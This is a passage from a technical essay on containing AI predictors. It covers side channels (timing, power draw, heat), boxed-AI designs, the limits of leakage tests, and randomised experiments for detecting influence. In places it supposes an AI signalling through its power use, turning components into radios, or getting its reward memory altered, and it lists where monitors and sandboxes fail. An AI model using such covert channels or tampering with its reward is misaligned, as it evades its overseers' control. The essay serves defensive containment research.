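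A mathematical proof covers only what its model includes, as the history of seL4 illustrates. Its confidentiality proof concerns whether secrets held by one program, called High, can influence another, called Low. It compares two runs that start identically except for the secret. If nothing Low can observe differs between the runs, no information has passed. This is close to the requirement for a causal cut, with the predictor as High and the predicted event as Low.

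The model determines which runs Low can tell apart. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 proofs did not model time. If Low got the same data in both runs but waited longer in one, the proofs would treat the runs as identical. They therefore ruled out storage channels visible to the kernel, but not timing channels. The seL4 Foundation has since announced a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, again under a list of assumptions.

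A program can also leak a secret while meeting its specification. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function whose specification allows it to return any whole number. A program that returns a secret number meets this specification. The original seL4 proofs avoided the problem by specifying everything observable exactly, but nobody can do that for processor details that the manufacturer doesn't publish.

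*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent timing leaks as they already prevent programs from reading one another's memory. The system divides the large caches so that two programs never use the same portion. Whenever it switches between programs, it resets the small caches and other temporary records inside each processor core. The reset time can depend on what the previous program did, so the system then waits until the longest possible reset would have finished.

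Tests on Arm and x86 processors showed that this mostly worked, but some of the processors' internal records had no reset instruction. Hardware designers later added one, called fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. Buckley and colleagues report that it increased the chip's circuitry by only 0.4 per cent and removed every known timing channel of this kind on that processor. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a RISC-V platform also had a large cache that the operating system could divide flexibly and reset one part at a time.

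The proof has been harder to produce than the hardware. Since nobody knows the exact order in which a processor uses its memory, the researchers track every address that a program might touch and try to prove that all of them lie within the program's own portion. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, recalls that the first attempt changed the kernel's model in more than 125 places where existing proofs relied on nothing changing. After the team repaired the first breakages, more than 685 remained. According to the seL4 Summit programme (2026), a new approach has removed their main cause. The full proof was still unfinished as of September 2026.

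Even when complete, it will cover only part of what a predictor does. Buckley and colleagues assume a single processor core and exclude temperature, power draw, radio waves and sound. They also exclude programs whose running time depends on their data, because an operating system can't be responsible for that. A large predictor running on thousands of graphics processors is far outside this model. The current work on one-way communication could still be useful, because a predictor has to receive data from the world, and the sender shouldn't be able to learn anything from how quickly the predictor accepts it.

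Cryptographers encountered the same problem with constant-time code, which never lets a secret determine which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Such code can take the same number of clock cycles for every secret. But running time is the number of cycles divided by the clock speed, which varies with power use and therefore with the data. The Hertzbleed researchers used this variation to recover complete keys from constant-time code for SIKE, then a candidate for a new encryption standard, even though the number of cycles stayed constant.

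Newer processor features have caused the same problem. In 2024, an attack called GoFetch exploited a feature of Apple's M-series chips that looks for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetches whatever is stored there. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the processor can do so anyway. A claim that a predictor runs in constant time is therefore valid only for a particular processor with particular settings, and engineers need to check it again when they change the hardware.

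### Which physical effects three containment proposals cover

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a limited objective with a physical box. The paper's boxed myopic AI is a reinforcement learner that shares a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside afterwards can affect that reward.

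An appendix to the 2019 preprint *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator enters text by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. At least one solid support has to cross the vacuum, so the designers would cancel what vibrations they can and mask the rest with noise. They also consider neutrinos, of which a human body blocks about one every few years.

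These measures limit how much information about the operator's behaviour can leave the room. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, but the design doesn't specify its electricity supply. An ordinary power cable would carry changes in the computer's power demand through every layer. This may not matter for the boxed AI, because a change in demand outside can't raise a reward that the operator gives inside, but it would matter for a predictor scored on events outside the room.

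A later version of the design, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), is closer to a predictor. The AI shows the operator some text about a possible event, and the operator states how likely the event is. The AI tries to make that estimate accurate, judging it against its own forecast of a log that records how events turned out. It doesn't model the log as depending on its actions, so it has no reason to rig the log. As with the epiphenomenal oracle, the cut is in the AI's beliefs, and the AI's power use can still affect the events in the log.

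Cohen and colleagues also warn that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The AI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, and try to get the operator to have that cell altered after leaving the room. Their safety theorem shows that the AI will probably abandon such beliefs eventually, assuming that they take more memory to represent than the truth does and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

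The guidelines by Babcock and colleagues cover more physical effects but guarantee nothing about them. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI might send messages by shaping the graph of its power use, or turn ordinary components into radios. They divide protections by cost into light measures such as firewalls and software sandboxes, medium ones such as specialised hardware, and heavy ones such as a data centre in a very inaccessible place. Every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, so they recommend several different layers. Most of these layers stop a program from gaining access it shouldn't have. A predictor that takes longer over some questions gains no such access, so none of the software layers would detect it.

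Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a much stronger result for a much narrower target, the software that carries out an AI agent's requests, such as reading a file or using a tool. They show that this software will carry out only requests that comply with a fixed policy. The proof treats the AI as a black box that might make any request the interface allows, so the result doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence or training. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework with four kinds of request. The verified policy confines file reading to one folder, permits only approved tools, and limits the number of steps.

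The guarantee assumes that everything the AI can do to the outside world passes through the interface. Moon and Varshney state that their model leaves out side channels, timing, simultaneous operations and hardware behaviour, so it covers none of the physical effects of a run. The design can still make those effects harder for the predictor to control. A step limit helps restrict how long a run can last, and an interface that accepts only a probability prevents the predictor from writing programs that vary the processor's load.

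### Where to spend a limited budget

The best order depends on how strongly the predicted event responds to each route, and on whether a measure works against routes that nobody has listed. For a typical forecast about companies, markets or politics, a sensible order is:

1. Keep live outcomes out of every score used to train or choose the predictor. This needs no new hardware and removes selection for unknown routes as well as known ones, though it doesn't stop a predictor that plans to use them.
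2. Release answers from a separate machine at set times, charge a flat fee, and use a standard substitute for failed runs. These steps hide the differences that people are most likely to notice, and cost mainly delay and some unused machine time.
3. Seal the logs until the event is over, clear the caches after each run, and keep the predictor off any computer whose behaviour it is forecasting.
4. Restrict the interface to the answer itself and run the predictor deterministically, without a clock or sensor readings. This takes more engineering, especially on graphics processors, but it also makes runs repeatable.
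5. Level the power draw if a run is large enough to affect the event. A single rack forecasting an election doesn't need this, but a 20-megawatt search forecasting local electricity prices does.
6. Pay for shielding last, unless something nearby could respond to the machine. If the forecast concerns equipment in the same room or the people who work there, controlling heat and sound should come straight after the first step.

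## Testing whether influence remains

Operators who have fixed the release times and levelled the power draw still need to check that these measures work on their own machine. Hardware engineers have a standard test for whether a signal leaks, but testing whether that signal changes the predicted event takes a different kind of experiment.

### Test vector leakage assessment

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) compares measurements of a device while it processes different inputs. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues first presented the method at a NIST workshop in 2011 and describe its use on encryption devices in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (2015). In the best-known version, the tester runs the device many times on one fixed input and many times on varying inputs, recording its power use throughout each run. If the power use doesn't depend on the input, the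 two sets of recordings should look alike.

For each moment in the run, the tester calculates Welch's t-statistic:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is the average measurement in each set, s is the standard deviation of the measurements and n is the number of recordings. The denominator is the uncertainty in the difference between the averages, so t is that difference in units of its uncertainty.

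The tester flags a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Scientists often use a threshold of about 2, but a recording can contain thousands of points, and chance alone would push many of them past 2. With large samples and a device that leaks nothing, t falls outside ±4.5 at any given point only about 6.8 times in a million. Goodwill and colleagues also require a second, independent set of recordings, and the device fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction in both sets.

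To apply this to a predictor, the operators could ask it one question repeatedly, mixed in with varied questions, and measure the power at the socket. Suppose the averages are 200.5 and 200.0 watts, the standard deviation is 5 watts, and there are 5,000 runs of each kind. The uncertainty in the difference is √(25/5,000 + 25/5,000) = 0.1 watts, so t is 5 and the machine fails. With only 2,500 runs of each kind, the same difference gives a t of about 3.5, and the machine passes. Mixing the questions matters because the machine and the instruments warm up over time, and the resulting drift in the readings could otherwise look like a leak.

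Testers can also sort the recordings by a value that the device computed. For a predictor, the natural value to use is whether its forecast was above or below 50 per cent, since a signal that differs between those groups could reveal an erased answer. Different comparisons can give very different results. On an unprotected smart card, Goodwill and colleagues measured a t of 74.9 when they compared fixed with varying inputs. But the highest t in one family of 128 tests on the same card was 4.17, so a tester who ran only those tests would have passed the card.

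### Why a pass is not proof of security

*POLARIS* (2025) describes an encryption device as protected with 99.999 per cent confidence if t stays within 4.5. This misreads the threshold, because the figure describes how rarely a device without a leak would fail at a given point, not how often a leaky device would pass. In the half-watt example with 2,500 runs of each kind, the leaky machine would pass about 83 per cent of the time. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which applies the test to an AI accelerator, likewise treats a device as secure against the simplest statistical attacks if the test can't tell the two sets apart. *Rosita++* (2021) is more careful and says a pass applies only to the inputs and number of recordings used in the test.

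The fullest criticism is Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, which examines the 2016 international standard based on TVLA. In three real devices, they found exploitable differences as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting one such difference with false alarm and miss rates of 5 per cent takes about 32,500 recordings, but the standard's lower level required only 10,000. Attackers have exploited even fainter leaks using up to 500 million recordings. Detecting a difference of 0.001 standard deviations would take nearly 52 million.

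The standard also produced too many false alarms. It allowed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at every point, so even with the repeat test, a device with no leak would fail more than half the time once its recordings were 600 points long. Repeating the test also makes real leaks harder to find, because each test uses only half the data. In one of Whitnall and Oswald's calculations, it cut the chance of detecting a leak at a given point from 52 to 9 per cent. They recommend a single test with a stricter threshold instead. ISO/IEC (2024) has since replaced the 2016 edition.

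Welch's test compares only averages, so it can miss a leak that changes the spread of the measurements. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, tested a small neural network that shuffled the order of its calculations to hide them. In one setting, t stayed within 4.5 at all 108,300 points, even with 25,000 recordings of each kind. A test that compared the whole distributions flagged three points, and measurements at two points chosen with that test revealed part of a secret weight. The same problem could affect a predictor's running time. Runs that always take five minutes have the same average as runs that take one minute or nine equally often, but only the nine-minute runs would exceed a customer's eight-minute timeout.

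*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) addresses two further problems with timing tests. One run can leave data in a cache that speeds up the next, so treating the measurements as independent can cause false alarms. With enough data, ordinary tests also flag differences too small to matter. The paper's method accounts for related measurements, and the tester sets in advance a limit below which differences count as negligible. The method flagged a known leak of about 20 clock cycles under a strict limit but not under a limit of 100 nanoseconds. A predictor's operators could set the limit at the shortest delay that customers or creditors would notice.

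Kario (2025) gives a stricter rule for concluding that encryption software has no timing leak. The test must find no leak, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference must also be narrower than one clock cycle. If the interval is wider, the tester needs more data.

### The erased-answer experiment

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) describe the closest published test of whether predictions change events in *Actions Have Consequences*. They assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. Random assignment is necessary because, for example, companies that a good predictor expects to fail will fail more often even if the prediction has no effect. The method detects influence through the message, so it would need to be changed to detect side channels.

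The erased-answer experiment described here makes that change. It is a proposal based on ordinary randomised trials, not an established method, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the questions, the date for checking each outcome, and the smallest shift that would matter.
2. Pick some of the questions at random, erase their answers before anyone reads them, and show the same blank page for each.
3. Run the predictor in one of two ways on these questions, chosen at random. For example, finish half of the runs in two minutes and stretch the other half to ten with dummy calculations.
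4. Compare how often the predicted events happened in the two groups.

In the earlier notation, this compares f(m₀, S_long, U) with f(m₀, S_short, U). The message is the same in both groups, and random assignment makes the rest of the world alike on average. If the erasure works, any difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from a side channel.

Since the operators choose the running time, the experiment shows whether events respond to it but not whether the predictor takes advantage of this. To test that, they can let the predictor set its own running time in one group and stretch every run to a standard length in the other. If the dummy calculations don't affect the forecasts, better scores in the first group would suggest that the predictor's choice of running time makes events easier to predict. The average rate of events might not reveal this, because such a predictor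 would make likely events likelier and unlikely ones less likely, and the two changes could cancel out.

In a third comparison, the machine stays idle for a random group of questions, again with the same blank page. This can reveal effects common to every run. In the electricity example, once the operators have levelled the power draw, comparing long runs with short ones would find nothing, but comparing questions that were run with questions that were not could still reveal the higher price. Armstrong's penalty makes a similar comparison, but it uses the AI's own estimates instead of real outcomes. Staff should submit the question in both groups, or the result will mix the effect of computing with the effect of asking.

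### What a million questions can detect

Suppose a service answers a million questions about separate events, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. It erases 1 per cent of the answers and splits those runs into two groups of 5,000. The uncertainty in the difference between the groups is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) = 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the smallest shift that the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is 2.8 times this, or about 2.2 points. Whitnall and Oswald's figures for a sample of 10,000 give the same answer.

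The experiment would easily detect the 30-point rise in a company's chance of failure caused by the creditors, and it would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the 3-point rise in the weaker version. It would detect a 1-point shift only about a quarter of the time, although a shift of that size across all million questions would change about 10,000 outcomes. For the 0.2-point effect on electricity prices, the chance of a positive result is about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

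Erasing more answers helps, but only slowly:

| Runs compared | Runs in each group | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers erased | 5,000 | 2.2 points |
| 10% of answers erased | 50,000 | 0.7 points |
| All answers erased | 500,000 | 0.22 points |
| The 99% of answers that people read | 495,000 | 0.23 points |

The last row describes an easier way to gain precision. If the dummy calculations leave the answers unchanged, the operators can also vary the running time at random when people will read the answer. This can reveal effects that depend on the message, such as creditors who worry about a delay only when the forecast is gloomy, but customers have to put up with the delays. Checking a counterfactual oracle still requires the erased runs, since its score comes from those runs.

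Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula would require only about 2,400 runs per group to detect a 2.2-point shift, but a test of that size would find the shift only about half the time because the formula sets the expected result exactly at the detection threshold. They also applied their method to data from an online fashion shop that placed recommendations at random. In the men's data, an item's position had a very small effect on clicks, which the method detected in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000.

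A negative result should be reported with the range of shifts that the data do not rule out. If the event happens in 80.3 per cent of long runs and 80.0 per cent of short ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 1.9 points. If the operators had decided beforehand that a 1-point shift would matter, they would need more data, as Kario's rule requires for timing.

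Even a precise average can hide effects that cancel out. Long runs might alarm the creditors of weak companies but reassure those of strong ones. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that equal averages can't rule out influence, although a difference in averages can reveal it. The operators can partly address this by sorting the questions into categories before the trial, perhaps using an older model's forecasts, and comparing the groups within each category, though each comparison will have less data.

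### How the results can mislead

The most direct problem is that an erased forecast can leak. Suppose long runs trigger an alert, and in half of those cases an engineer reads the log and tells customers the forecast. If reading the forecast lowers the chance of the event by 5 points, the long runs will show a 2.5-point drop that has nothing to do with their length. Operators can check for this with Gower-Winter and Krempl's method. Before erasing each answer, they replace it with a high or low forecast chosen at random, keeping the length the same. If the outcomes differ between the high and low forecasts, the erased text is reaching somebody. Operators shouldn't use this test where a leaked false forecast could cause harm.

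Staff can also distort the result if they know which group a run belongs to. An engineer who would investigate a long run in normal service is part of the side channel, so that reaction should count, but one who investigates only because of the trial adds an effect absent from normal service. Software should assign the groups, and whoever records the outcomes should see only question numbers. Staff may still recognize a long run from the power meter, so the operators can ask them afterwards to guess the groups. If the guesses are better than chance, the staff were not fully blind. The predictor should not have access to the group assignment either, so the operators should decide which answers to erase only after each run ends.

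Errors can arise if the operators measure outcomes too early or if an effect lasts into the next question. If they check outcomes after a month, they will miss the effect of a log that someone opens in the second month. Analysing only the outcomes already known can also mislead, because a company's failure is known at once but its survival only when the period ends. If a long run at noon raises electricity prices all afternoon, high prices will also follow a short run at one o'clock, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Assigning whole days to long or short runs reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent results. With 100 days and one price a day, the smallest shift that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 22 points.

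Testing many routes makes false alarms more likely. If operators test 20 routes that have no effect, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by 20 for each test keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent, but raises the smallest detectable shift from 2.2 to about 3.1 points. Splitting the 10,000 runs among the routes would raise it further. Varying every route independently in all 10,000 runs is better because each comparison then uses all the data.

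The operators should also compare runs with every route at its highest setting against runs with every route at its lowest. Effects too small to detect one at a time can add up, as they did in Thompson's circuit. Twenty routes that each shift an event by 0.2 points in the same direction could shift it by 4 points in total.
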